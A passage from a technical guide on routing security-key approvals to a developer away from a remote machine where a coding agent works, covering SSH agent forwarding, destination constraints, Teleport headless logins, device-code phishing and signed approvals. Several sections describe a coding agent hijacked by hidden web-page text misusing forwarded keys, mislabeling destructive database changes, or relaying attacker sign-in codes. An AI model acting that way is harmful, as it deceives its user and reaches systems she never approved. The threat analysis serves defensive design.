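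A lost network connection can also leave a dead socket in place until the SSH server detects the loss. With `ClientAliveInterval 15` set, the server checks the connection every 15 seconds and, by default, disconnects after three unanswered checks, or about 45 seconds.

1Password users can run into another form of this problem. An `IdentityAgent` line in the SSH settings overrides `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, so a workstation with its own copy of 1Password may ignore the forwarded socket. 1Password suggests applying that line only outside SSH sessions, which the settings can detect through the `SSH_TTY` variable. Its Git signing program also relies on that variable. A coding agent started at the desk won't have `SSH_TTY`, so its requests probably still go to the office screen.

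### Testing the forwarded path

The developer should run these tests from the coding agent's own session, because a fresh terminal may work when the old session doesn't.

1. Run `ssh-add -l`. It should list the key on the device she is holding.
2. In a scratch repository, run `timeout 60 git commit --allow-empty -S -m test` and ignore the prompt. The commit should fail. If it succeeds, the key doesn't need a person.
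3. Run it again and approve. `git log --show-signature -1` shows which key signed, provided Git has a list of trusted signers.
4. Close the SSH connection, wait a minute and repeat. A prompt on the remote machine's own screen or an error is the expected result.
5. Reconnect and repeat without restarting the coding agent. This catches the stale socket.

With 1Password, she should lock the vault before step 2. An approval covers every process running under the same user account on the remote host, so a successful commit may only show that she approved an earlier request.

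### Containers, and keys that need no touch

Containers on the developer's own computer can use the same mechanism without an SSH connection. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in isolation, does this automatically. According to Docker's *Credentials*, if `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` is set on the host, the sandbox gets a forwarded connection to the host's SSH agent and its own `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures but can't read or copy the private key.

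Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* begins its steps for signing commits by running `ssh-add ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` on the host. The filename suggests an ordinary key file. Once the developer has loaded the key, the coding agent in the sandbox can sign any number of commits while she is away. If the key also gives access to servers, the agent can log in to any that the sandbox's network rules let it reach.

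Docker's automatic forwarding is more generous than what Miller's specification asks of SSH software, which should not forward by default.

To require a person's approval again, the developer can load an `-sk` key on the host instead. She can also load the ordinary key with `ssh-add -c`, which makes the SSH agent ask for confirmation before each use. The confirmation dialog requires `ssh-askpass` and appears on the host's screen, where a program that controls the desktop could click it. Docker's instructions tell Git to use the first key that `ssh-add -L` lists, so a developer with several keys should check which one comes first. She can run the commit test inside the sandbox to check whether the touch works.

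Since release 10.1, OpenSSH's agent has kept its sockets in `~/.ssh/agent` instead of `/tmp`, so that programs confined to `/tmp` can no longer use the keys. This may break home-made containers that mount the socket from `/tmp`. A container that mounts the whole home directory may now gain access to the agent, so an inventory of sockets should include `~/.ssh/agent`.

### Web sign-ins need another route

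SSH agent forwarding carries SSH logins and signatures, but not browser sign-ins on the remote host, which use WebAuthn. OpenSSH's agent has refused WebAuthn requests since *release 8.4* (2020), so that a remote host with a forwarded agent can't use it to sign in to the developer's websites.

USB/IP (USB over IP) makes a USB device on one computer appear on another across the network. A security key plugged into the developer's laptop then appears to be plugged into the remote host, where unmodified browsers and other programs can use it. USB/IP needs software on both machines and administrator rights to attach the device, which containers and hosted environments often don't give. It can't forward a built-in fingerprint reader that isn't a USB device. While the key is attached to the remote host, the developer can't use it on her laptop. She would also type any PIN on the remote host, where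 a compromised system could record it.

In 2022 Matthew Garrett, a security developer who blogs as mjg59, found a way to send web sign-ins through a forwarded SSH agent. OpenSSH communicates with security keys through the same library that a browser uses. The main obstacle is the restriction added in release 8.4, which the developer removes by starting her local SSH agent with `-O no-restrict-websafe`. A program on the remote host loads the key handle supplied by the website into the forwarded agent as if it were an SSH key, then asks the agent to sign the website's challenge. The security key blinks on her laptop, and the program repackages the signature in the format the website requires.

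Garrett had to modify an SSH library to do this. OpenSSH also requires a public key when loading a key but doesn't check that it matches, so he supplied an invented one. The method remains a demonstration. Garrett wondered how to get browsers to use it, and in April 2025 a reader was still asking whether he had released it. He also points out that a compromised remote host could get the developer to touch her key for a website of the attacker's choosing.

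Remote Desktop, Microsoft's protocol for controlling a Windows computer from another machine, has the most finished version of this forwarding, called WebAuthn redirection. In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how it works after building its own version. When a website in the remote session requests a security key, Windows hashes the sign-in data, including the site's address and its challenge, and sends the hash to the developer's computer through the Remote Desktop connection. Her computer passes the hash to a local authenticator, she touches the authenticator, and the response goes back to the remote session. In Unit 42's version, the authenticator can also be a fingerprint reader or a phone. The phone's Bluetooth proximity check still works because the phone is close to her computer.

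The remote machine has to run Windows, and the developer's client has to support redirection. Microsoft's Windows client supports it, but its macOS, iOS, Android and Linux clients don't. FreeRDP, a free client, added support in version 3.25.0 in April 2026. Remote machines running Windows 11 version 25H2 or later send the full sign-in data, while those running earlier versions or Windows Server 2019 or 2022 send only the 32-byte hash. Unit 42's first version worked with only some servers because the public Windows interface for security keys doesn't accept a hash alone.

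| Route | What it carries | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH agent forwarding | Commit signatures, SSH logins, Git pushes over SSH | A live SSH connection and a key that requires a person | Web sign-ins, and old sessions without a stable socket path |
| USB/IP | Anything a USB security key can do | Software and administrator rights on both machines | Locked-down hosts, and local use of the key at the same time |
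| Garrett's method | Web sign-ins | A less restricted SSH agent and custom software | Ordinary browsers |
| Remote Desktop redirection | Web sign-ins | A remote Windows machine and a client that supports it | Macs and Linux hosts, and Microsoft's clients outside Windows |

### The 20 commits

In the invented working day, the coding agent makes 20 commits between 10:00 and 14:00, each needing the developer's approval. Suppose the agent runs on her office Mac with the stable link in place, and she connects to it from a café between 10:40 and 12:10.

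| Time | Commits | Where the prompt appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 to 10:40, not connected | 3 | The office screen |
| 10:40 to 12:10, connected | 8 | Her laptop in the café |
| 12:10 to 14:00, not connected | 9 | The office screen |

She can approve eight of the 20, assuming each unanswered commit times out and the coding agent carries on. Otherwise the commit at 10:06 is still waiting on the office screen when she connects, and she has to cancel it and run it again. To approve all 20, she would have to stay connected for four hours and respond every 12 minutes. With a security key, she may have only about 30 seconds each time before the request fails.

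In the other settings, forwarding depends on what she can connect to. When she is away from the laptop that runs her dev container, a prompt reaches her only if she can log in to the laptop from another device and the container uses the redirected socket. A cloud development environment can forward requests while her editor is connected to it. A CI job, or a cloud agent that runs without a connection from her, cannot forward requests to her device.

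Forwarding doesn't help with the two operations that most need her, the database change at 11:00 and the package release at 13:00. She is connected at 11:00, but both operations require a touch during a browser sign-in. Remote Desktop redirection doesn't help either, because the office machine is a Mac.

The database step would work if the team applied such changes through an SSH login to a server that accepts only her touch-protected key. She would get the request at the café at 11:00 and touch her key once. She could then stop requiring approval for commits, which don't need a person, so that if her key blinked while she was away, the request would normally be for the production database.

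## Limiting what a forwarded key can be used for

A forwarded SSH agent answers requests from any program running under the developer's account on the office machine. It also answers requests from anyone with administrator rights there, since file permissions don't stop an administrator.

An attacker who controls the office machine, or who misleads the coding agent with hidden text in a web page, can use those requests to log in as her to any server that accepts one of her keys, including servers reachable only from inside the company network. The attacker's access often outlasts her connection, even though the private key stays on her laptop, because a single login is enough to add the attacker's own key to the next server.

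### Matrix.org, 2019

Matrix.org runs a server for Matrix, an open chat protocol. On 13 March 2019 an attacker broke into Matrix.org's out-of-date copy of the CI program Jenkins, and from there reached an old Mac Pro that tested the mobile apps. The attacker left a trap on the Mac that waited for someone to log in with a forwarded SSH agent, then used that person's keys to log in as administrator to as many other machines as possible and add the attacker's public key to each one.

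On 4 April, 22 days after the break-in, a member of the operations team logged in for maintenance with forwarding on for convenience, which triggered the trap. The next day the attacker hijacked another developer's SSH agent on a production server and got into two more hosts. The team eventually found the attacker's key on 19 machines. It rebuilt its servers from scratch because the attacker had gained administrator control. It also logged everyone out because the attacker had accessed the production database, and advised users to change their passwords because the attacker had probably copied the password hashes.

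The team had followed the usual advice to forward only to hosts you trust. Several members had turned forwarding on for every `matrix.org` machine, reasoning that they could trust their own servers. Afterwards they disabled forwarding on the servers and concluded that people should generally never use it.

Bernat, in *Safer SSH agent forwarding*, recommends SSH's jump host option, `ssh -J`, over agent forwarding for someone who only needs to pass through one machine to reach another. The login to the far machine then happens on the laptop, and the machine in the middle only relays encrypted traffic. This doesn't help when a coding agent on the office machine has to open the connection itself. The developer then either forwards her SSH agent or leaves a credential on the office machine.

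### A touch for the wrong request

A touch-protected key would have slowed the Matrix.org attacker. Each login needs its own signature, so the key would have blinked for a touch once for every machine the attacker tried to log in to. This gives less protection against an attacker who wants access to only one machine, since a single touch is enough.

In *SSH agent restriction*, a January 2022 design note, Miller argues that confirmation pop-ups are fairly easy to phish because they show neither the destination server nor the path the request took to the laptop. He thinks a touch on a FIDO key gives a little more protection but has the same weakness. In a reader discussion, LWN's *Comments on "Restricting SSH agent keys"* (2022), he described an attack in which the attacker waits for the user to do something that needs a touch, then gets another request in first.

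When a coding agent signs often, a hostile program doesn't have to wait long for a chance to misuse the key. In the invented working day, the coding agent makes eight commits while the developer is connected from a café between 10:40 and 12:10. A hostile program on the office machine can watch for `git commit` and, just before it runs, request a signature that logs in to the production server. Her key blinks. She has been touching it every 12 minutes, so she touches it again and the login succeeds. The key then blinks again for the commit, and she probably assumes that the first touch didn't register.

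The only trace on her side is that she touched the key nine times for eight commits. A more careful attacker could drop one commit's signing request, leaving that commit unsigned, and the numbers would match.

An unexpected prompt is a good warning for someone who types `ssh` herself, because she sees the prompt a second later and one at any other time stands out. It is a much weaker warning for someone whose coding agent decides when to commit, because she doesn't know when the next prompt is due and so can't recognise one that shouldn't be there. The usual reply to concerns about forwarded keys relies on this warning. For example, in *SSH Agent Forwarding Security* (2024), a thread on 1Password's forum, Michael_Mercuri told a user that a forwarded key can't be used without the owner's explicit knowledge.

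The reply works again once commits no longer need a touch. Her key should then blink only for the database change at about 11:00, so a blink at 11:40 would be worth investigating.

### How long one approval lasts

Some tools let one approval cover many signatures:

| Tool or setting | What one approval covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH `-sk` key, touch required | One signature | At once |
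| Key loaded with `ssh-add -c` | One signature | At once |
| YubiKey smart-card or OpenPGP key with the "cached" touch policy | Any signature with that key | After 15 seconds |
| Secretive, with a key left unlocked | Any signature with that key | When the chosen time runs out |
| 1Password, forwarded | Any use of that key from the remote host under the same user account | At the end of the session, or when 1Password locks |

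Even the 15-second cache helps an attacker. The hostile program can wait for a genuine touch and send its own request a second later, instead of getting in first and causing an extra blink. The key will sign without blinking, so the developer has no sign that anything happened.

When an approval lasts longer, an attacker doesn't need to time a request. If she approves the 10:42 commit in 1Password, the other seven commits go through without a prompt, and so does any login with the same key until she disconnects at 12:10. 1Password limits the damage by approving each key separately, so using another key from the remote host triggers a new prompt. A developer who signs with one key and logs in with another therefore doesn't approve use of the login key when she approves a commit. OpenSSH's standard agent, by contrast, offers the remote host every ordinary key it holds.

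An approval can also outlast the first session, because OpenSSH can reuse an open connection for later sessions without a new signature. The `ControlMaster ask` setting makes the client ask before each reuse, but Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.3 patches five security bugs and drops legacy rekeying support* (2026) reports that the client didn't ask in one mode until release 10.3.

### Destination constraints, with two hops

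Since version 8.9, OpenSSH has let the developer limit where a key can log in. She sets the limits when she loads the key into the SSH agent on her laptop. Suppose the coding agent on the office machine has to log in to a database server as the user `deploy`:

```
ssh-add -h "office.example.org" \
        -h "office.example.org>deploy@db.example.org" \
        ~/.ssh/login_sk
```

The first `-h` allows logins from the laptop to the office machine. The second allows logins through the office machine to the database server, but only as `deploy`. The quotation marks stop the shell from treating `>` as an instruction to write to a file.

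The enforcement works like this:

1. `ssh-add` looks up the host keys of both machines and gives them to the SSH agent along with the login key. A host key is the key with which an SSH server proves its identity.
2. The developer connects to the office machine. Her SSH client first sends the SSH agent a session binding. This contains the office machine's host key, an identifier for the connection, and the office machine's signature over that identifier. The SSH agent checks the signature, so it knows which server is at the other end.
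3. The client requests a signature for the login. The office machine is on the list, so the security key blinks and she touches it.
4. Later, the coding agent runs `ssh deploy@db.example.org` on the office machine, and that SSH client contacts the forwarded socket. The laptop's client opens a new connection to the SSH agent and binds it to the office machine, this time marking it as forwarded.
5. The client on the office machine connects to the database server and sends a binding with that server's host key. The SSH agent now has the whole path, from the office machine to the database server.
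6. The client requests a signature for the login. The data to sign names the user `deploy` and includes the database server's host key, an addition that OpenSSH calls host-bound authentication. The SSH agent compares the user, the host key and the path with the constraints.
7. Everything matches, so the security key blinks again. She touches it and the login goes through.

The signed data in step 6 includes the host key, so a signature made for the database server cannot be used anywhere else. Miller's earlier design left the host key out, which would have let an attacker who had the host key of one permitted server sign a binding for a connection to a different server.

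| Attempt with this key | Result |
|---|---|
| Laptop to office machine | Allowed |
| Office machine to database server as `deploy` | Allowed |
| Office machine to database server as `root` | Refused, because the list names only `deploy` |
| Office machine to any other server | Refused, because the server isn't listed |
| Laptop straight to database server | Refused, because the list allows only the route through the office machine |
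| Any login from the database server onwards | Refused, and the key doesn't appear there at all |

The laptop, the office machine and the database server all need OpenSSH 8.9 or later, because the SSH agent refuses a forwarded login request that doesn't include the host key. The SSH server software on the first hop can be older. A Git push over SSH from the office machine is also a second hop, so it works with a constrained key only if the code host supports the extension that adds the host key to the request. An SSH agent that doesn't support constraints rejects the key instead of loading it without restrictions.

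### What the constraints leave open

A hostile office machine can still use whatever she delegated to it. Whenever she is connected, it can request a login to the database server as `deploy`, and it gets in if she touches the key while that request is waiting. It can also let other machines use the key through it, for instance with a relay tool such as `socat`. Miller recommends thinking of each constraint as permission to use a key *through* a host, and trusting it only slightly more than the host itself. An attacker can make the path look longer than it is, but can't fake the final destination.

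Bernat calls the protection quite limited and still advises against forwarding. At Matrix.org, if the person who logged in on 4 April had listed two servers, the trap could have used that key on only those two, but a list covering all of production would have changed very little.

Bernat's fallback is a temporary SSH agent that holds a single key and asks for confirmation before each signature. The command `ssh-agent ssh -o AddKeysToAgent=confirm -o ForwardAgent=yes`, followed by the host name, starts the agent and connects to the host. This works with old servers, but the key can still be used to log in to any server that accepts it, and the confirmation prompt doesn't show which server.

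Constraints also depend on how the request reaches the laptop. According to the manual in FreeBSD's copy of OpenSSH, `ssh` signals to the SSH agent that a client is remote, and other forwarding tools may bypass restrictions on remote clients. Code editors and sandboxes often use their own methods to pass the SSH agent's socket into a container. A coding agent in such a container probably counts as local, so it can use the key for any login she allowed from the laptop.

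A constrained key can't sign Git commits. The SSH agent can check a login request's destination against the list, but a commit has no destination, so the SSH agent refuses to sign it. Miller wrote in 2022 that a later version might allow keys to be forwarded for Git signing only, although the SSH agent would then have to trust every machine on the path. He also expected confirmation and touch dialogs to show more about the path.

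Neither change appears in the announcements from release 10.4 in July 2026 to 10.6p2 in November. Release 10.4 limited the length of usernames in constraints (OpenSSH, 2026). Linuxiac's *OpenSSH 10.6 Released with Security Hardening, Post-Quantum Support* mentions new controls for where SSH agents put their sockets. Hansteen's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (2026) reprints the notes for an emergency fix to password logins on some Linux systems. The developer should still assume that a prompt won't show where the login is going.

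Release 10.5, in August, fixed a hole in the constraints. A developer can lock her SSH agent with `ssh-add -x` before she leaves her desk. Before the fix, a locked agent refused session bindings, so it had no record that a connection was forwarded, and a remote host could get past the restrictions on her keys. Everywan's *Locking the SSH agent disabled its own restrictions*, a vendor's blog post, gives the flaw's severity score as 3.5 out of 10 and expresses concern that nobody will prioritise it. Anyone who relies on constraints needs the fix on the laptop, where the SSH agent runs.

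### Setting up and testing a restricted key

1. **Make a key for logins only.** On the laptop, run `ssh-keygen -t ed25519-sk -f ~/.ssh/login_sk`. Add the public key to `authorized_keys` on the office machine and for `deploy` on the database server. On the database server, put `restrict,command="..."` at the start of the line, with the path of the program that applies database changes between the quotation marks. The key can then run only that program.
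2. **Sign commits with a different key.** Make it on the office machine, in the secure chip if possible, and register it with the code host for signing only. No server should accept it for logins. Commits then don't need forwarding and continue when the laptop disconnects. A hijacked coding agent could still sign commits in the developer's name, but it couldn't log in anywhere with that key.
3. **Forward to one host.** Keep `ForwardAgent yes` under the office machine's name and nowhere else. Administrators of other servers can set `AllowAgentForwarding no`. They shouldn't rely on `DisableForwarding` on old servers, because OpenSSH found that it had failed to turn off agent forwarding and fixed it only in release 10.0.
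4. **Get the host keys.** `ssh-keygen -F db.example.org` shows whether the laptop knows the database server's key. If it prints nothing, ask the administrator for the key and add it to `known_hosts`. The `ssh-add` manual from OpenBSD, the project that develops OpenSSH, also describes a `-H` option for keeping such keys in a separate file.
5. **Start with an empty SSH agent.** `ssh-agent $SHELL` opens a shell with its own. Load the login key there with the constraints and connect to the office machine from that shell. Remove any `IdentityAgent` line that applies to this host, because it would override the new SSH agent.
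6. **Look for keys that skip the touch.** Since 10.5, OpenSSH tries security-key logins that need no touch before those that do. Run `ssh -Z deploy@db.example.org` on the office machine to see the order. If the server accepts a key that needs no touch, the login will go through without one, so remove that key from the server.

The tests should run in the coding agent's own session on the office machine:

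1. Log in to the database server as `deploy` with a change that does nothing, and touch the key when it blinks. Do it again immediately. The key should blink again. If it doesn't, something has cached the approval or reused the open connection.
2. Copy `login_sk.pub` to the office machine and run `echo test | ssh-keygen -Y sign -n test -f login_sk.pub`. The SSH agent should refuse without a blink. A blink means that the key has no constraints. If the developer runs the SSH agent in debug mode, its log should mention a "destination-constrained key" and an "unidentified signature".
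3. Try a server that isn't on the list. A refusal proves nothing if the server wouldn't have accepted the key anyway, so first add the public key to a scratch server. Load the key without any `-h` options and log in to the scratch server from the office machine, which should work after a touch. Then run `ssh-add -D` on the laptop to empty the SSH agent, load the key again with its constraints, and repeat the login. This time it should fail with "Permission denied", and the security key shouldn't blink.

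## Approving a remote action from a phone or second computer

Forwarding a key request needs a live SSH connection, and the blinking light doesn't show the developer what she is approving. Another design keeps her security key out of the remote session altogether. The remote program contacts a server, and the server asks the developer on a device she has with her:

1. A program on the remote machine, such as a command that the coding agent has started, sends a request to an approval server and waits.
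2. The server stores the request under an identifier. It notifies the developer, or the program prints a link for her to open.
3. She reads the request on her phone or laptop and confirms it with an authenticator on that device, for example a passkey on the phone.
4. The server checks her response, then issues a credential to the waiting program or carries out the action itself.

The authenticator only works with the device in front of the user, so the proximity rule for passkeys doesn't prevent her from approving a remote action. But that rule also stops a remote attacker from getting a sign-in approved. In this design, any remote machine that can create a request can wait for her approval, so she has to recognise which requests are hers.

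### Teleport's headless authentication

Teleport is a product that companies use to control logins to servers and to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers. Its command-line client is called `tsh`. Teleport's *Headless Authentication* describes a mode for remote machines that can't run a browser or reach a security key. Suppose the coding agent has to log in to a database server as `deploy`:

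1. The coding agent runs `tsh ssh --headless --proxy=proxy.example.com --user=alice deploy@db`.
2. `tsh` sends a request to Teleport's proxy, which asks Teleport's authentication service to store it.
3. `tsh` prints a web address that ends in the request's identifier, and waits. It also prints a `tsh headless approve` command that the developer can run on another computer instead.
4. She opens the address in the browser on her laptop and approves the login with her security key.
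5. `tsh` generates a new private key in memory and sends Teleport only the public key. Teleport returns certificates for it that expire after one minute.
6. `tsh` logs in to the database server with those certificates.

`tsh` writes neither the key nor the certificates to disk. On Linux it also tries to lock its memory, so that other users of a shared machine can't recover the secrets from swap space. macOS and Windows don't support this lock, and Teleport recommends using headless mode only on Linux.

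The mode covers four commands: `tsh ls` for listing servers, `tsh ssh`, `tsh scp` for copying files, and `tsh proxy kube` for Kubernetes tools. Teleport plans to add others, but a coding agent can't yet use the mode to open a database connection directly. Each command needs its own approval. That suits one production change a day, but a coding agent that logs in 30 times to read log files would need 30 touches.

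An approval covers only the login. The SSH session accepts any command that `deploy` may run, and it probably stays open after the one-minute certificate expires. `tsh proxy kube` gives broader access because it starts a background proxy that later Kubernetes commands use. Running one Kubernetes command right after the approval and another two minutes later shows whether the access lasts that long.

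Teleport turns headless mode on automatically for any cluster that uses WebAuthn, or multi-factor checks through single sign-on, so a team may allow remote approvals without having planned to. Setting `headless: false` in the cluster's authentication settings turns them off.

### The device code flow and its phishing problem

Many command-line tools use a more common method, the device code flow. It belongs to OAuth, the standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. GitHub's command-line tool uses it for `gh auth login`. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, set out the flow in 2019 as RFC 8628, with televisions and printers in mind:

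1. The program asks the sign-in server for codes. The server returns a long device code, which the program keeps, and a short user code for the person.
2. The program displays the user code and a web address.
3. The person opens the address on another device, signs in, types the code and approves.
4. The program contacts the server every few seconds with the device code. After the approval, it receives an access token.

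These steps don't connect the person who approves with the machine that requested the code. An attacker can run step 1 and send the genuine code to a victim in a message that looks like a meeting invitation. The victim opens the real sign-in page and touches her security key, and the attacker's program collects the token. A security key normally defeats phishing because it doesn't sign for fake websites, but it doesn't stop this attack because the sign-in page is real.

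In February 2025, Microsoft reported attacks of this kind by a group it calls Storm-2372, which had been active since August 2024. Coding agents make the trick easier, because a developer who regularly gets sign-in codes from her agent has reason to expect one. A hijacked agent could even show her an attacker's code in her own terminal.

RFC 8628 recommends that codes expire quickly and that the sign-in page ask people to confirm they have the device with them. The confirmation doesn't help much when the device is a rented server in another city. In 2025 Microsoft advised blocking this sign-in flow wherever possible. Draft guidance from the IETF's OAuth working group on sign-ins that span two devices favours methods that resist this kind of phishing, such as FIDO sign-in with a Bluetooth proximity check.

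A developer using a coding agent is safest if she starts the sign-in herself, in a terminal she opened for it, and refuses any code that arrives in a message. Over SSH, she can often avoid the code by using an ordinary browser sign-in and forwarding its return address through the connection.

Teleport's link has a similar weakness. A hijacked coding agent could request a login to a different server and send her that link. The page would be genuine and her key would work.

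### Requests that reach her phone directly

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards built on OAuth, has a method that needs neither a link nor a code. It is called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA:

1. The program identifies itself to the sign-in server with its own credential and names the person who should approve. It can add a short message and suggest how long the request should last.
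2. The server returns a request identifier and an expiry time.
3. The server contacts the person through a channel it already has, typically an app on her phone.
4. She approves or rejects the request there.
5. The program collects its token by checking back with the server, or the server notifies it.

An attacker now needs the program's credential to send approval requests. But that credential may sit on the office machine, where a hijacked coding agent could use it to send repeated requests until the developer approves one by mistake. At the FIDO Alliance's Authenticate 2026 conference, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST warned that policies for AI agents must avoid "consent exhaustion", according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

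The short message is meant to appear on both the requesting screen and the phone, so that the person can compare them. A developer who is away can't see the requesting screen, so she needs a description that makes sense by itself. Another OAuth standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the program send a structured description in place of a broad permission such as "database write". For the invented database change, it might look like this:

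```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "database_change",
  "locations": ["https://migrate.example.org"],
  "actions": ["apply"],
  "identifier": "orders-production",
  "script_sha256": "9f2c...e1"
}]
```

The standard requires only the `type` field and leaves each service to define what its types contain. The last field, invented for this example, holds a hash of the script that will change the database.

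*Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the company's own account of Envoy, a new product that combines rich authorization requests with CIBA. Rich authorization requests let a shopping assistant place orders without access to payment settings. With CIBA, an assistant that finds a flight overnight can hold the fare and send the airline, times and price to the customer's phone for approval in the morning.

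The server should build the description of the action from the script itself, because a mistaken or hijacked coding agent can describe a deletion as a routine update. The service that receives the token also has to compare the approved details with the action, because otherwise a token approved for adding one column also works for deleting a table.

### Signing the action itself

An approval server could record that the developer clicked "approve". A signature over the description is stronger evidence, because changing the description afterwards would invalidate the signature.

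Ordinary WebAuthn can already do this. In a sign-in, the website sends a random value called a challenge, which the authenticator's signature covers. Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* suggests replacing the random value with the hash of a file. For approvals, the server should also mix in a fresh random value and an expiry time, because with the file's hash alone, an old approval of the same script would still verify:

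```
challenge = SHA-256(request ID ‖ random value ‖ database ‖ script hash ‖ expiry time)
```

The symbol ‖ means the server joins the values in a fixed order and format. After the touch, the server recalculates the challenge from the script it is about to run and checks the signature against it. If one character of the script has changed, the check fails. The signature also covers the website's address and the flags for user presence and user verification, so the server can require a PIN or fingerprint.

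Delitz (2026) notes in *Passkey Signing* that only WebAuthn software can read a passkey signature, so a PDF reader or an auditor's tool can't. This drawback matters for contracts but is acceptable for a team that checks approvals on its own server.

Yubico's newer method produces a plain signature. Yubico (2026) launched YubiKey 5.8, a new version of its keys' firmware, on 21 July with preview support for a WebAuthn signing extension. The extension creates a signing key separate from the login key. According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, it works in four stages:

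1. The developer touches the key once for setup. The YubiKey creates the private material, keeps it, and returns public material that the approval server stores.
2. The server can derive any number of new public keys from that material without the YubiKey. Each derived key comes with a "ticket".
3. To sign, the computer usually hashes the message and sends the hash and the ticket to the YubiKey. She touches it. The YubiKey recreates the matching private key, signs exactly the bytes it received and discards that key.
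4. Anyone with the derived public key can check the signature with standard software.

Deriving a new public key each time stops different organisations from recognising the same YubiKey. This is useful for identity documents but adds little for an approval server inside one company.

| | Ordinary WebAuthn, with the action in the challenge | YubiKey 5.8 signing extension |
|---|---|---|
| What the key signs | The challenge's hash with the website's address and the flags | Exactly the bytes sent to it |
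| How the server knows about the touch | A flag in every signature | A rule fixed when the key pair is made |
| Browser support | Wide | No stable browser, as of September 2026 |
| Ready for production | Yes | No, by Yubico's own warning |

Delitz explains that the extension's signatures carry no flags, so the server has to check the touch rule in the attestation, a signed statement that the authenticator makes when it creates the key pair. A server that skips this check can't distinguish a touched signature from an automatic one. Automatic signatures are a real possibility, since the original proposal to W3C, *Add "sign" extension* (Lundberg, 2024), listed "possibly unattended" signing among the extension's uses.

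At Yubico's hackathon in August, several teams used the extension to require a touch before an AI agent moved money or modified a database. Yubico's *Code and connections* reports that two projects showed that changing a single byte after approval makes the signature check fail, as it would with any sound digital signature. Another project used the same hardware to give a whole fleet of AI agents authority for a set period with one touch, so the person approved actions that nobody had described yet.

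### The March 2026 designs

Yubico presented two larger designs around the RSA security conference in March 2026. Both descriptions come from companies that sell the parts.

In the design with IBM and Auth0, a company that sells sign-in services, IBM's AI agents propose actions and a policy engine lets the routine ones go ahead. For a risky action, Auth0 sends a CIBA request with a description such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", and the person approves it by tapping a YubiKey. Kaul, an IBM Consulting partner who co-wrote Yubico's post about the design, claims that the tap ties the approval to a specific verified identity and provides "non-repudiation", meaning that the person can't later deny having approved the action.

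That overstates what a tap proves. A tap shows that somebody was there, but identifying that person also takes a PIN or a fingerprint. It counts as approval of the $500,000 figure only if the signed data includes that figure, and the post doesn't explain how the design ensures this. The policy engine matters just as much, because nobody is asked to approve a destructive action that the engine classes as routine.

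In Yubico's design with Delinea, which sells software for controlling administrator access, a person uses a YubiKey to sign a Role Delegation Token, a statement of the approved action with its scope and limits (Yubico, 2026). Delinea's platform is supposed to stop the workflow until it has the signature. Albert Biketi, Yubico's chief product and technology officer, described hardware proof without enforcement as "a signature with no enforcement point". He is right, and home-made systems also need something that blocks an action until it is signed. The companies offered early access from the second quarter of 2026.

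### When the computer displays one action and the key signs another

The YubiKey receives a hash and has no screen, so it can't show the developer what she is approving. Suppose malicious software controls the browser on her laptop. The approval page displays "add a column to the orders table" while the software sends the key the hash for "delete the customers table". The light blinks as usual, she touches the key, and it produces a valid signature for the deletion.

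The key can prove only that the signed bytes haven't changed since signing and, if its rules require a touch, that somebody touched it. It can't prove that whoever touched it saw a description of those bytes. Yubico's *Beyond the login* gives the example of requiring a touch before an AI workflow alters the structure of a production database. That requirement would stop an unattended workflow, but the touch wouldn't show that the person had read the right change.

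The attack is harder if the server builds the challenge from a script it has already stored, because malicious software on her laptop can then only get her to approve a request that exists on the server. The attacker would have to submit a harmful script, usually from the remote machine, and change what her laptop displays. This is still safer than forwarding, where a hostile office machine alone could get her to approve the wrong request.

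Some habits and rules keep those two machines apart:

- She opens the request on the device she is holding. If she opens it by sharing the office machine's screen, the machine that made the request also controls what she reads.
- For a change that nobody can undo, she reads the description on her phone and touches the key on her laptop. An attacker then has to control both devices. A second approver with a separate computer achieves the same.
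- The server refuses some scripts whatever anyone approves, for example those that delete tables.

If her laptop also runs a coding agent that can operate the browser, that agent could click "approve", but she would still have to provide the touch herself.

### Standards work to late 2026

PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* reports that W3C published WebAuthn Level 3 as a finished standard on 25 August 2026 and that its working group will develop new features in Level 4. The signing extension is among the candidates. Lundberg of Yubico submitted it in May 2024. In September 2026, Delitz found that it was still an open proposal, with a fifth draft in preparation.

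W3C's *PROPOSED Web Authentication Working Group Charter* (2026) includes this kind of signing in the group's scope and lists "agentic AI" as a use. At the time of the proposal, the group had not published a draft of Level 4 and expected to finish in the last quarter of 2028. The charter excludes binding rules for prompts, so even a finished standard would not require browsers to show people what they are signing, which matters most for approvals.

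A separate W3C community group on signing documents with passkeys started on 17 August. It plans to build on the same extension and will not define new authenticator behaviour. By Delitz's count, it had six participants in early September, none from a browser maker.

The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced an Agentic Authentication working group on 28 April, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. One of its aims is "verifiable user instructions", a phishing-resistant way for people to authorise AI agents to perform only approved actions. Google and Mastercard contributed existing designs to the Alliance's payments group for purchases that an AI agent makes on someone's behalf, but developers have no comparable design yet for a standard way to approve a database change.

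NIST was also still collecting views. Galluzzo said at the Authenticate conference that a concept paper published in February had drawn about 650 emailed responses, and that the agency was looking for baseline requirements, such as how to identify AI agents and confirm that someone delegated a task to them. At the same conference, Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face verification, raised the case of an AI agent that has a valid passkey login when nobody has verified the specific intent behind its action.

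### Telling a developer who isn't there

A developer has to know about an approval request to answer it. Claude Code can alert them through hooks, which are commands that run at set points in a session. In a session on a remote host, a `Notification` hook can start a script on that host once a permission prompt has waited about six seconds, and the script can post to a messaging service. Other hooks run when Claude finishes responding (`Stop`) and when an error from Anthropic's service ends its turn (`StopFailure`).

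The developer adds the hooks to `~/.claude/settings.json` on the host before she starts the session. Her script should forward only the fields the alert needs, because the `Stop` event includes Claude's last message, which may contain code. The script should also print nothing and exit with code 0, since the output of a `Stop` hook can make Claude continue working.

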